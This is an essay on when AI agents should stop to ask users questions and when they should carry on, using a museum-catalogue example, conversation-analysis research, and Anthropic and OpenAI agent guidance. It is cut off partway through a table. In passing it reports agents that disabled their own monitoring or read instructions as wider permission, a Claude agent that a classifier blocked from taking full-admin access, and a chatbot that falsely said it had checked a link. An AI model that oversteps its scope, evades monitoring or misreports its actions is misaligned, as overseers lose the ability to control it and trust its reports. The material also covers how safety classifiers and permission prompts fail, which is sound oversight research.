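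Suppose Ines, who looks after the photographs in a small museum, tells an agent at six on Thursday evening, "Move the catalogue into the new system and put it online," and then goes home. At twenty past six, the agent finds that 40 of the catalogue's 3,000 records give two different dates for the same photograph. If it stops to ask which date to use, she won't see the question until she gets in at nine the next morning. Her answer may take ten seconds, but the job will be delayed by more than fourteen hours.

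### The case for carrying on

The agent can keep working overnight, because the doubt affects only 40 records and it can move the other 2,960. It can even move the 40 if it keeps both dates, marks the records and lists them in its report. When Ines arrives, the catalogue has been moved and she has one short list to go through. An agent that stops at every doubt may well stop again soon after she resolves the first one, perhaps when she has just gone into a meeting.

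People who delegate to other people expect much the same. A good decorator working in an empty house rings the owner before knocking through a wall, but not about each crack in the plaster. This is consistent with the case for persistence, which is only that not every doubt justifies a call.

The two views also disagree about where the agent's right to continue comes from. Ruth's agent relied on a series of short permissions, one for each chance to speak that she let pass. Ines is asleep at midnight, so she can't give permission this way. On the rival view, her silence doesn't matter because she gave one long permission when she handed over the job, and the only question is how much it covered.

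Some companies already leave agents to work overnight. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes one such customer, Nuro, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nuro's research agents run through the night and have finished code changes ready for people to review in the morning. This review makes the arrangement much safer, because the changes are only proposals, and a mistake should waste some computing time and lead to a rejected proposal.

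### When nobody answers

A program that runs an agent needs a way to handle a question when nobody is there to answer it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, if the reply might take longer than the program can reasonably stay running, the developer can have the program save the session, shut down, and resume later. A long wait then uses little computing power, but work on the catalogue still makes no progress in the meantime.

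The obvious alternative is to put a time limit on the question. In *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a developer describes working alongside Claude Code one day in July. It asked which of several approaches to take. The developer stopped to think, then looked back and found that it had picked one and started work. This happened twice more. The cause was a new feature that made the agent choose for itself if a question went unanswered for 60 seconds.

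Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, points out that without such a feature, work stays stopped for as long as the user is away, and explains a setting that lets users decide how long a question waits before the agent continues. According to a report on nocode.tech, the timer never applied to requests for permission or for approval of a plan. Some teams had already switched off their permission prompts, the report notes, which left questions as the only thing that could stop the agent.

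A 60-second timer runs out whether the user has gone home or is still thinking. It would have kept Ines from losing a night, but it took the decision away from the developer. It also breaks the rule that someone who asks a question should wait for the answer, at least when the question looks like any other.

The agent can avoid this by announcing a default. Ruth's agent could do so with Owen's branch by saying, "I'll keep both dates unless you tell me otherwise by seven." The default has to be something the agent may properly do alone, such as keeping both dates. If Ines hasn't already agreed to publishing the catalogue, the agent shouldn't publish it just because nobody objected.

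Answers can also arrive after the agent has stopped waiting. In June 2026 a user of Cursor, another coding tool, complained in *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior* that answers sent after its time limit didn't go through and left the chat stuck. The user asked for late answers either to reach the model or to return a clear notice that they hadn't, and for an option to turn the limit off. If Ines wakes at two and types "use the earlier date", the agent should go back and change the records it has already moved. It can do that only if it chose a reversible action and kept a list of those records.

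### How people use a coding agent

The fullest evidence on how long people let an agent run is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies had built on Claude. The researchers measured an agent's turn from when Claude started work to when it stopped, whether it had finished, asked a question or been interrupted by the user.

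The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had hardly changed in months, but the longest turns grew. The longest one in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That threshold fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users doubled and people came back from holidays to what may have been more narrowly defined work.

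So at that time, people mostly used Claude Code in quick exchanges, and a job like Ines's would have been very unusual. But the figures cover only interactive sessions, so they probably leave out many jobs that nobody was watching.

The longest turns lengthened smoothly, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that this suggests users were extending more trust to models that could already have worked for longer, which supports the case for persistence. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of times a person stepped in per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

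The researchers also cite METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, which estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. They caution against a direct comparison, since METR measured how long the work would take a person, and its tests involved no users to consult and no real consequences.

As users gained experience, they more often let Claude run with every action approved automatically, from roughly 20 per cent of sessions among those with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. They also interrupted it more often, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

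Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change may have other causes. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed its settings, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

This is weaker support for leaving an agent alone than it first appears. The experienced users stopped approving each step, but they interrupted more often, so many of them must still have been watching. Ines can't interrupt at midnight, and a user who goes home gives up both kinds of supervision.

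In the data from other companies' agents, people were less involved in harder work. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when nobody was. Only 0.8 per cent of all calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

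That last figure is reassuring about a single call, but less so about a long run. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 200 calls would contain one or two. They surely aren't, and many runs must contain none, but an agent that works all night has more chances to make one than an agent that works for 45 seconds.

Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking needless questions. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude presents a plan before it starts, may also have affected the count.

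The researchers had Claude sort 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. These were the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share (%) | Why people interrupted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35 | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32 |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
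| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to go on alone | 7 |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12 | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change what they were asking for | 5 |

A defender of persistence could argue that many of these stops were avoidable. A user who is about to leave can first supply the passwords and describe the job more exactly, which would prevent a good part of the 12 and 13 per cent. The largest group, choices between approaches, is harder to judge because the table doesn't separate the choices that belong to the user from those the user delegated the work to avoid.

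The table's data on user interruptions supports this view less well. In nearly a third of interruptions, the user supplied missing context or corrected the agent. The agent could have learned some of this by asking more questions at the start. Users probably thought of the rest only when they saw what the agent was doing, and a user who leaves it running overnight can't see that until the morning.

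All of this comes from one company's products, Claude did the classifying, and the Claude Code data are overwhelmingly about software. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but Ines has no such test for whether a photograph dates from 1911 or 1917.

### Fewer approvals

Since that study, Anthropic has stopped making step-by-step approval the norm. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode". In this mode, a separate program called a classifier checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

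Anthropic's main reason is that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, many of them probably without reading. It also ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one of the prompts they saw with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

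The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own files. But evidence from real use also supports the study's finding. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

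Simon Willison, who blogs about software, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

These results show that a person who is asked for approval often enough misses most of an agent's mistakes, which removes one objection to leaving the agent alone. They don't show that a person does equally badly when making one considered decision at the right moment.

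### What the companies' guidance asks of an agent

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, accepts much of the case for persistence. It notes that confirming every step would often be impractical, and that too many trivial confirmations could train users to approve everything. But it requires the agent and the user to share an understanding of what the agent may do, what it may spend or change along the way, and when it must pause. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare this to a consultant who works for a client under an agreed scope of work.

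The agent must stay within its scope, and even if it is sure that going further would help the user, it has to ask for a wider scope first. Every scope also has a time limit, after which the agent stops until it gets a new scope. The same limits apply to any other agents it brings in to help.

Within the scope, OpenAI wants the model to ask few questions. The model should assume that users want what an ordinary reasonable person would want, make a safe guess where it can, and state its assumptions. It should be more careful when it can act on the world. If an agent is unsure what the user wants, it should choose the action that would do the least irreversible damage if it has misunderstood. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", it should ask before doing anything with serious consequences.

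The most practical guidance concerns side effects. An agent should prefer reversible actions, especially those it can reverse itself without making work for the user. It might make a backup or do a trial run before an irreversible step, and it should keep a clear record of what it did. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the recommended response, the assistant offers a list of the newsletters first and suggests archiving the emails instead of deleting them.

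Someone who favours persistence could fairly object to half of that answer. Archiving is easy to undo, so the assistant could archive the emails at once, say that it has done so, and wait for a reply only before unsubscribing. The answer as written stops the whole job until the user replies, so a user who sent the request just before going out will come back to find nothing done.

Anthropic's two 2026 publications on Claude Code have a different emphasis. In the February study, Anthropic reports that it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and urges other developers to do the same. It also argues against requiring people to approve every action, because it considers it more important that they can see what is happening and intervene. For irreversible steps, Anthropic relies partly on the classifier, which works independently of Claude's judgement, but it still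 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

OpenAI and Anthropic both want an agent to take ordinary steps without asking permission, and both treat irreversible steps as a special case. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agreement made before the work begins, while Anthropic puts more on questions and checks during the work. OpenAI's approach works better when the user is away, since they may not see a question asked during the work.

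OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models that take more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version adds guidance on oversight and revises the part on side effects, according to the notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. It also adds a default on following relevant social norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

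Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases.

Published guidance is also only a target for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it.

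### The reply from conversation analysis

A conversation analyst can accept nearly all of this and still deny that delegated work is free of turn-taking rules. Sacks and colleagues described a range of turn-taking systems that differ in how much is settled in advance, with conversation at one end. People in a conversation settle one turn at a time. In a debate, the order of all the turns is set before anyone speaks, with the two sides alternating, and ceremonies also settle a great deal in advance.

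Meetings with a chair fall between conversation and debate. The chair has the right to speak first and again after each speaker, and can use those turns to choose who goes next. Sacks and colleagues also observed that turns tend to get longer as a system allocates more of them in advance. A debater with a ten-minute slot can talk past a hundred transition-relevance places without seeming rude, but must stop when the ten minutes are up.

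Delegation may be another such system. If so, an agent that makes 200 calls without stopping is following the rules, as the debater is, provided the user gave it a turn that long. Its duty is then to stop where it and the user agreed it would. No conversation analyst seems to have studied delegation to agents in these terms, and OpenAI's comparison with a consultant comes from business, but the comparison fits this view well.

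For Ines's job, the agent might start at six by reading the catalogue for three minutes, before moving any records and while she is still putting on her coat. It would find some of the problems and send her a plan short enough to read standing up. She would change one line and agree to the rest.

| What may come up | What they agree at six | What the agent does in the night |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph has two dates | Keep both and mark the record | Carries on, and lists the records in its report |
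| A record won't transfer | Skip it, but stop if more than 50 fail | Carries on after 12 failures |
| The new catalogue is ready to go online | Wait for Ines | Prepares a private preview and stops there |
| The old catalogue is no longer needed | Leave it alone | Doesn't touch it |
| It is seven in the morning | Stop, finished or not | Writes its report |

Under this plan, the question about dates takes a few seconds, when it would have held up the work all night. The most important stop, before publishing, also comes where it delays the work least, because publishing has to come last anyway and Ines will be at her desk soon after the agent gets that far. An agent can often arrange its work this way, with the reversible steps first and the doubtful ones at the end, so that it reaches the doubtful ones at about the time someone is there to decide.

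The limit of 50 failures also covers problems that nobody could list in advance, since that many failures would suggest that the plan rests on a mistake. It lets the agent keep working until the task is plainly in trouble.

Some evidence suggests that people take this kind of checkpoint seriously. When Claude Code presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for permission prompts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because most permission prompts were probably for harmless commands, and rejecting a plan doesn't show that the user found a real mistake in it. But users could hardly have rejected that many plans without giving them some thought.

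However, agreeing a plan may make Ines less watchful afterwards. Zheng and colleagues found that people who had answered an assistant's questions were more likely to accept a faulty answer. The morning report should therefore put the 40 doubtful dates and the 12 failures at the top.

### Whether an agent will keep to the plan

An agreement is only useful if the agent respects it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had read routine instructions as wider permission (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). Anthropic describes a milder internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and a classifier blocked Claude when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

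The program that runs the agent should therefore enforce as much of the plan as it can. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a fixed format that lists the tools the agent may use, the latest time it may work and the most it may spend, so that software can check these limits. In Ines's case, the program can stop the agent at seven and withhold the tool that publishes the catalogue until she is back.

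It can't enforce everything. She has to rely on the model to judge whether two dates really conflict or one is the date of the photograph and the other the date of the print.

Making a plan also takes effort that a 45-second job doesn't justify. For short jobs, a product setting can establish the agreement instead. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user has already selected an option that applies code changes automatically, so the assistant fixes the fault and says what it changed. The user agreed to this once, in the settings, and the scope of that agreement is clear.

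The hardest cases to plan for are the ones nobody foresaw. Suppose that at one in the morning the agent finds 200 photographs on loan from another museum, with a note that forbids copying the records into any other system. Ines never mentioned them and may not have known about the note. Her instruction to move the catalogue appears to cover them, but, like Owen's branch, they may not be hers to decide about. The agent should leave the 200 where they are, move everything else and report what it did.

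It can do that only because the loans are separable. If the old system could export only all the records or none, the agent would have no safe way to continue and would have to stop and message Ines, even though she is asleep. They could have agreed at six whether such a message should ring her phone or wait until morning. Either way, the agent would be asking a question in the middle of its long turn, and the ordinary rules of conversation would apply to it. Sacks and colleagues suspected that conversation was the basic system and that debates and ceremonies were altered forms of it. Delegation seems to be another altered form, since the agent and the user need conversation to set it up and again when it breaks down.

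## The view that human conversational norms cannot serve as rules for machines

Some of the researchers who know the rules of human conversation best deny that those rules can also apply to an agent. The earlier sections are based on the assumption that they can. Most of these researchers work in ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday life. Harold Garfinkel led its development in the early 1960s, and conversation analysis grew out of it.

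People who hold this view give three separate reasons. First, the rules of conversation don't produce talk the way a program's instructions produce its output. Second, a machine has much less access than a person to what is going on around it. Third, a norm binds only those whom others can blame for breaking it.

### Rules that people use

Button (1990) argued that the rules of human conversation can't serve as rules for machines in *Going up a blind alley*, a chapter of *Computers and Conversation*, a book on what conversation analysis could offer designers of computer systems. *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules* (Chapman, 1992) describes the contrast Button drew between the two kinds of rules. A computer's rules are written down inside it and cause what it does, so it can't break them. People mostly can't state the rules of conversation and can break them at will, but a rule still applies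 to someone who has broken it. If a man refuses to shake hands at an introduction, for example, the other person will use the rule about handshakes to conclude that he is rude.

People can also use a rule to change their situation. Hirst (1991), in *Does Conversation Analysis Have a Role in Computational Linguistics?*, quotes Heritage's example of a rule that people greet only those they know. A man who greets a stranger may be breaking the rule. But if the stranger is a new colleague at his office, the man is more likely to be using the rule to treat the colleague as an acquaintance.

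One system Button criticized was the Advice System, a program by David Frohlich and Paul Luff that followed turn-taking rules while giving advice on British welfare benefits. They counted 36 ways in which one kind of turn could follow another, and the program ruled out ten or eleven of them. For example, it didn't let a user ask a question and then add a statement. Hirst objects that people do this naturally: "Can I get disability benefits? I broke my arm at work last week." The program strictly enforced the rule that a speaker should stop after asking a question. For people, that rule is only an expectation, and nobody would think the injured worker had broken it.

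Button also argued that the 1974 rules don't specify when they apply. They cover what a listener should do at a transition-relevance place, but not how to recognise one. Ethnomethodologists hold that no one can list all the conditions for applying any such rule, so people have to judge each new case, as courts do when they decide whether an old law covers a new situation.

Michael Norman and Peter Thomas, replying in the same book, agreed that a program doesn't use the rules the way people do, but didn't think this prevented learning from them. Hirst answered that a program can store rules as information and choose when to invoke them, and that some programs already decided new cases by comparing them with old ones. Fordham and Gilbert (1995), in *On the nature of rules and conversation*, argued that Button's idea of computation was too narrow, since a neural network uses rules very differently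 from a grammar.

Chapman's reply is the most useful for thinking about agents. On an Ethernet, a kind of local computer network, only one computer may transmit at a time. No computer on the network contains this rule, and none could enforce it alone, because a computer can't tell when another is about to start. Sometimes two start together, garble each other's messages, detect the collision and send again, rather as Janet stopped and tried later when Penny kept talking. The rule doesn't cause the computers' behaviour, and it still applies when they break it. Chapman concludes that computers can follow rules of this kind, which lack only the last feature of conversational rules, their force as social norms.

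Language models have weakened Button's argument further. A model learns a tendency to answer questions and to stop after asking them, instead of following turn-taking rules that someone programmed line by line. It can depart from that tendency, as it can from a developer's written instructions.

Some ethnomethodologists think their criticism of hand-written rules also applies to machine learning. Reeves (2022), in *Navigating Incommensurability Between Ethnomethodology, Conversation Analysis, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it does because the criticism is about what words like "understanding" mean. On this view, a model that stops in all the right places still isn't doing what a person does when waiting for an answer.

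That may be so, but a stopping rule doesn't depend on it. Ruth needs her agent to leave Owen's branch alone until she replies, and she can check whether it did without deciding whether it understood why. For the most dangerous steps, she may even prefer the kind of rule that Button said computers have. A program that withholds the delete command until she approves it is a good safeguard, even though it models conversation poorly.

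Button's point about unstated conditions is a stronger objection. Even a rule that sounds definite, such as "Ask before deleting a colleague's work", leaves it unclear whether an agent must ask before deleting a branch that Owen began and Ruth finished. A person or a model has to judge whether the rule applies, so a developer can't remove the need for judgement by copying out the rules of conversation.

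### What the photocopier could detect

The argument about access rests on a study of people trying to use a photocopier. For *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) filmed first-time users of a large copier at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. An attached computer displayed instructions one step at a time. Suchman encouraged people to work in pairs so that they would tell each other what they thought was happening.

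The computer first prompted users to specify the job they wanted done. It then selected a plan for that job and treated their actions as steps in it. After that it relied on sensors, which could detect that a cover had closed or that someone had pressed a button. It couldn't hear the users, see the pages or determine what the users were trying to do.

Suchman wrote out each session in four columns. Two held what the users did, divided into what the machine could detect and what it couldn't. The other two held what the machine displayed and the designer's reason for displaying it. Nearly everything that made the users' behaviour intelligible, including all their talk, fell in the column for what the machine couldn't detect.

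The design often worked. When one pair repeated a job with the document already in place, the computer skipped the loading instructions and went straight to the start button. It had no record of what they had done before and couldn't detect the document, but it had registered that the cover was closed, which was enough on that occasion.

Later the same pair wanted two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier needed loose pages for this, so they first made a single-sided copy to work from. When they then asked for the two-sided copies, they again described the document as bound, and the computer displayed instructions to start copying the bound journal again. They waited for it to register that they had finished that part. One of them tried lifting the lid and putting it down again, saying, "Maybe it'll think we're done." Eventually they went back to the question about whether the document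 was bound, and one of them said "Not anymore" as they changed the answer to no.

Other mistakes went unnoticed for longer. Users were instructed to slide a small document cover over the page, but several closed the whole lid that contained it. This returned the machine to an earlier state, so it displayed the earlier instruction to open the lid. People take a new instruction after an action as a sign that the action was right, and one pair interpreted it that way and ended up in a loop. Users who noticed that an instruction had come back wondered whether they were supposed to repeat the step for the next page.

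These users treated the machine's displays as turns in a conversation. They took a new instruction as approval, silence as a sign that they hadn't finished, and a repeated instruction as a request to repeat or correct an action. These are sensible readings of what a person says, and the designer had relied on them to some extent. The readings failed because the machine repeated instructions for a reason no human instructor would have.

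A present-day agent has far better access than the copier did. The pair could type "it isn't bound any more", and the agent would probably adjust. In some ways an agent now has more access than its user, since Ruth's agent can read all 27 branches while she sees a few lines of its report. But it has no access to what she has just agreed with Owen in the corridor unless one of them writes it down.

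Human colleagues who work remotely don't know about the corridor either, but they manage by changing how they talk. Suchman describes a 1982 study by Burke in which people explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, they gave brief descriptions and watched for signs of trouble. On the telephone, they listened for confirmation instead. When they couldn't interact at all, they tended to explain too much in advance. Unequal access is therefore a reason for an agent to keep the norms people use for checking and to check more things in words.

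### When any speech counts as a turn

A more basic problem for voice agents is that they may not be able to tell whether anyone is talking to them. In *Everything Counts*, Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025) studied video recordings of people in France interacting with two such systems. One was Pepper, a robot that talked with museum visitors in 2022. The other was ChatGPT's voice mode, which people used in 2025 while playing cards or reading the newspaper.

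ChatGPT composed much better replies than Pepper, but both seem to have timed their replies crudely, by detecting speech and waiting for a silence. They could therefore treat any speech as a turn that called for a response, including an "uh huh" that meant "go on" or a remark to somebody else at the table.

The people in the recordings planned their talk around this. They communicated with each other through gestures the machine couldn't detect, in what Rudaz and colleagues call "aside sequences". One first-time user began with the habits of ordinary conversation and gradually gave them up. The analysis examines three excerpts closely, so it shows how people cope but not how often they have to. Systems that predict the end of a turn from intonation and grammar already existed, but were still rare in commercial products.

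An unwanted reply during a card game is a nuisance, but the same method could do real harm if a voice agent asked for permission to send an email and then mistook its user's "yes, go ahead" to another player for approval. A rule that an agent should wait for an answer is of little use if the agent can't recognise one. Until it can, a designer might reasonably require a less natural form of approval, such as pressing a button or repeating the recipient's name.

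### Who answers for a breach

Chapman thought the real difficulty for computers was the force of social norms, not the form of the rules. Suchman describes the rules of conversation as "relentlessly meaningful", though neither strictly optional nor obligatory. If Ruth's human assistant asked about Owen's branch and then deleted it without waiting for an answer, the assistant would have to explain this to both of them and might not get such a job again.

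Chapman suggested that a program could partly meet this demand by explaining its actions, helping to find the source of a misunderstanding and working with the other person to correct it. Chatbots now appear to do this, but Pütz and Esposito (2024) argue in *Performance without understanding* that the person, not the chatbot, actually repairs the misunderstanding.

Their examples come from their conversations with ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. They wrote, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke," and it offered sympathy about the violin. When they mentioned small pieces of glass, it switched to advice about broken bottles without acknowledging the change. In another version, they wrote that they had meant "the other thing". It apologised for the misunderstanding and then said that someone had dropped a bottle, which was also wrong.

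Pütz and Esposito also asked ChatGPT whether 9791 was a prime number, which it is. ChatGPT said no and gave as its reason that 97 times 101 is 9797. When they asked if it was sure, it apologised and said 9791 was prime. When they asked again, it apologised again and went back to its first answer. They conclude that the model was following the direction of the user's questions and that its corrections were right only by accident.

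These few conversations are with a model that was obsolete long before late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what current models understand. In the 2026 experiment with mathematics problems, some models kept nearly all their correct answers when a user questioned them. But the argument about accountability doesn't depend on how often a model is right. A person who apologizes usually gives something up and makes some commitment to do better, but the model did neither when it apologized about 9791.

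Users still demand explanations from chatbots. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for exchanges in which users pursued an error over several turns. Erdal found 24 and analysed six in detail. Some users told the chatbot what they knew to be true, or tested it with questions they could already answer. Others complained to it directly, or asked it to confirm their theory of what had gone wrong, for instance that it had deceived them.

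The title comes from a user who wanted a web page with software for a laptop. After several wrong links, the user gave up and complained, calling the chatbot both "a robot" and "mister". The chatbot replied that the link might have changed "since I last checked", though according to Erdal it had never checked anything. Erdal calls this "performative accountability", where the user treats the model as answerable and the model generates the sort of explanation an answerable person would give.

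Erdal looked only for conversations in which users did this, so the study doesn't show how many users do. It suggests that an agent's explanations need evidence to support them. An agent that uses tools has an advantage over the chatbot because the program can log its actions. If the agent tells the user that a link worked earlier, the log will show whether it opened the link. A developer could require the agent to check the log before explaining a mistake, and could let the user see the relevant entry.

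An agent that accurately explains its mistake is still not accountable for it. If it deletes Owen's branch, Owen will complain to Ruth, and Ruth may complain to the company that sold her the agent. Their complaints may lead the company to change it. A norm can therefore govern what an agent does by binding the people who build and deploy it.

### Findings as design requirements

If the norms bind designers, a designer can adopt them without claiming that the agent takes part in conversation. Reeves (2019) recommends roughly this for voice interfaces in *Conversation considered harmful?*, arguing that designers confuse alternating input and output with conversation, in which people work out together what they mean. Instead of "conversational design", Reeves proposes "conversation-sensitive design", in which designers consider how a device fits into the talk of the people around it.

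IBM's framework of conversational patterns is one attempt to turn findings about talk into requirements. As Chapman says, whether such requirements improve a product has to be tested by experiment. An early study by Pirkko Raudaskoski, which Hirst describes, shows why. Raudaskoski tested a simulated telephone message service that could start a repair in five ways modelled on human talk, from "Sorry?" to an explicit guess. One caller wanted to leave a message for Eve. The system failed to understand her replies and kept asking what she wanted to do, but she thought it was asking for the message itself. She then went on to her next message, for Fred, believing she had left the first, although the system had not understood any of it.

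Raudaskoski concluded that a computer's repair questions should show exactly where the trouble is rather than copy the questions people ask. That is still a use of conversation analysis. The human pattern showed what the caller needed to know, and in the experiment the human wording didn't supply it.

Designers can also copy the wrong feature. In *What is “conversational” about conversational technologies, products, and services?*, Stokoe, Albert and Pearl (2026) observe that companies often use "conversational" to mean informal and friendly. Designers also commonly copy the speed of conversation. People leave an average gap of about a quarter of a second between turns, and OpenAI cited research on this when it launched a voice model. One of the researchers complained that the company had treated the average as a benchmark, although a longer or shorter gap carries meaning in conversation.

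Stokoe and colleagues compare responses to a customer who phones a holiday company and explains that she is "a lady of a certain age" who can't manage the website. The salesperson laughs sympathetically and lets her continue, and she then says she wants to make a booking. A bank's chatbot couldn't interpret her opening words. A language model could, but it replied with a greeting, several reassurances, an offer to handle everything and two questions about her trip before she had made a request. An agent that responded this way might start on the booking before she had said where she wanted to go.

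They also warn against using an ideal of good conversation as a test. People also make hasty assumptions and talk at confusing length, so they would fail many of the tests researchers set for language models. Conversation analysts try to describe talk without grading it.

### From "people do this" to "an agent ought to"

Conversation analysts report which norms people hold one another to. A report that people expect something is not itself a reason to provide it, so any argument from how people talk to how an agent should behave needs a further reason.

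Some of what people do in conversation would be wrong in an agent. Suchman reprints part of a medical consultation in which a patient says that chemotherapy won't have lasting effects on having children, then asks, "will it?" The doctor says nothing for 2.2 seconds. "It will?" the patient asks, and the doctor says, "I'm afraid so." The silence let the doctor avoid being the first to state the bad news. Analysts can explain how this works, but a developer can still decide that an agent should give bad news in words.

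An argument for waiting after a question therefore needs another premise. The most plausible one is that a developer should not let an agent invite people to rely on it and then let them down without warning. People expect someone who asks them a question to wait for the answer. Users will probably expect the same of an agent, and may put off thinking about the matter because nothing seems likely to happen yet. So the agent should wait, or should say beforehand how long it will wait and what it will do then.

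This premise is a moral one, and transcripts can't establish it. But it explains what was wrong with the 60-second timer, which settled a choice the developer was still considering. It also avoids much of the case against conversational norms, because it puts the duty on the people who make the agent, who can answer for a breach, and doesn't require the agent to follow the rule as a person would.

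This argument depends on what users actually expect, which can change. The first-time user in the French recordings dropped the habits of ordinary conversation after some experience with a voice agent. If users came to assume that agents never wait, they would no longer rely on an agent's question in the same way. A developer might then have to restore the expectation that agents wait before anyone could benefit from it.

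Reliance also can't explain why Ruth's agent should have asked about Owen's branch in the first place, because an agent that deletes the branch without asking hasn't led her to expect a pause. The objection to such a deletion is that Owen's work was not the agent's to destroy, and this objection doesn't depend on turn-taking norms.

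## What chat training teaches models about asking

An agent can follow a norm about asking only if its model tends to ask, and that tendency depends partly on the model's training. Most agents run on models that were first trained as chat assistants. Researchers' measurements show that these models seldom ask, and several researchers suspect that chat training is the cause.

### One reply at a time

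A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations in which an assistant answers well. In preference training, it writes two or more replies to the same message, a person or another AI model picks the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like that more likely.

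One common method of preference training is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Let h be the conversation so far, a the reply that the rater preferred and b the one that the rater rejected. Let π(a | h) be the probability that the model now gives to reply a, and π₀(a | h) the probability it gave before this stage. Training increases

log [π(a | h) / π₀(a | h)] − log [π(b | h) / π₀(b | h)]

so the preferred reply gains ground on the rejected one. The formula contains the conversation before the reply but nothing that comes after it. If a question would have led to a better answer one turn later, that can affect training only through the rater's choice.

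Suppose Gwen types, "Write me a short speech for Saturday." One reply is a polished wedding speech, and the other asks, "What's the occasion?" To a rater who has no speech to give and sees only these two replies, the speech looks like finished work and the question like a delay. But Gwen is speaking at a colleague's retirement party, so the wedding speech is useless to her. If she had answered the question, she would have had a good speech a minute later.

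Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that this is why models so often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. They call this speculation, and they didn't study human raters at work. The best-known evidence for it comes from a study published a year earlier.

### Grounding Gaps

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared models with people at the same points in the same conversations. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave another emotional support, taught them English or tried to persuade them to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a model the conversation so far, told it to play that role, and had it write the next message. They then replaced the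 model's message with the human original before moving on to the next turn, so the model's mistakes never built up.

GPT-4 labelled the human and GPT-3.5 messages for three kinds of grounding. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more about something already understood, and an acknowledgement, such as "I see", only acknowledges the previous message. GPT-3.5's messages were on average 77.5 per cent less likely than the human ones to contain these.

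That average covers wide variation between tasks. In emotional support, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9 per cent of turns and GPT-3.5 in 10.8 per cent, but in the English lessons the figures were 12.0 and 11.6 per cent. Clarifications were rare for everyone. Human teachers made them in 3.8 per cent of turns and human persuaders in 0.3 per cent, while GPT-3.5 made them in 0.6 per cent of turns as a teacher and never in the other two roles.

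To look for the cause, the researchers repeated the emotional-support test with other models. They also trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, so they could test it after each stage of training.

| Who wrote the supporter's turns | Follow-up questions (% of turns) | Acknowledgements (%) | Clarifications (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
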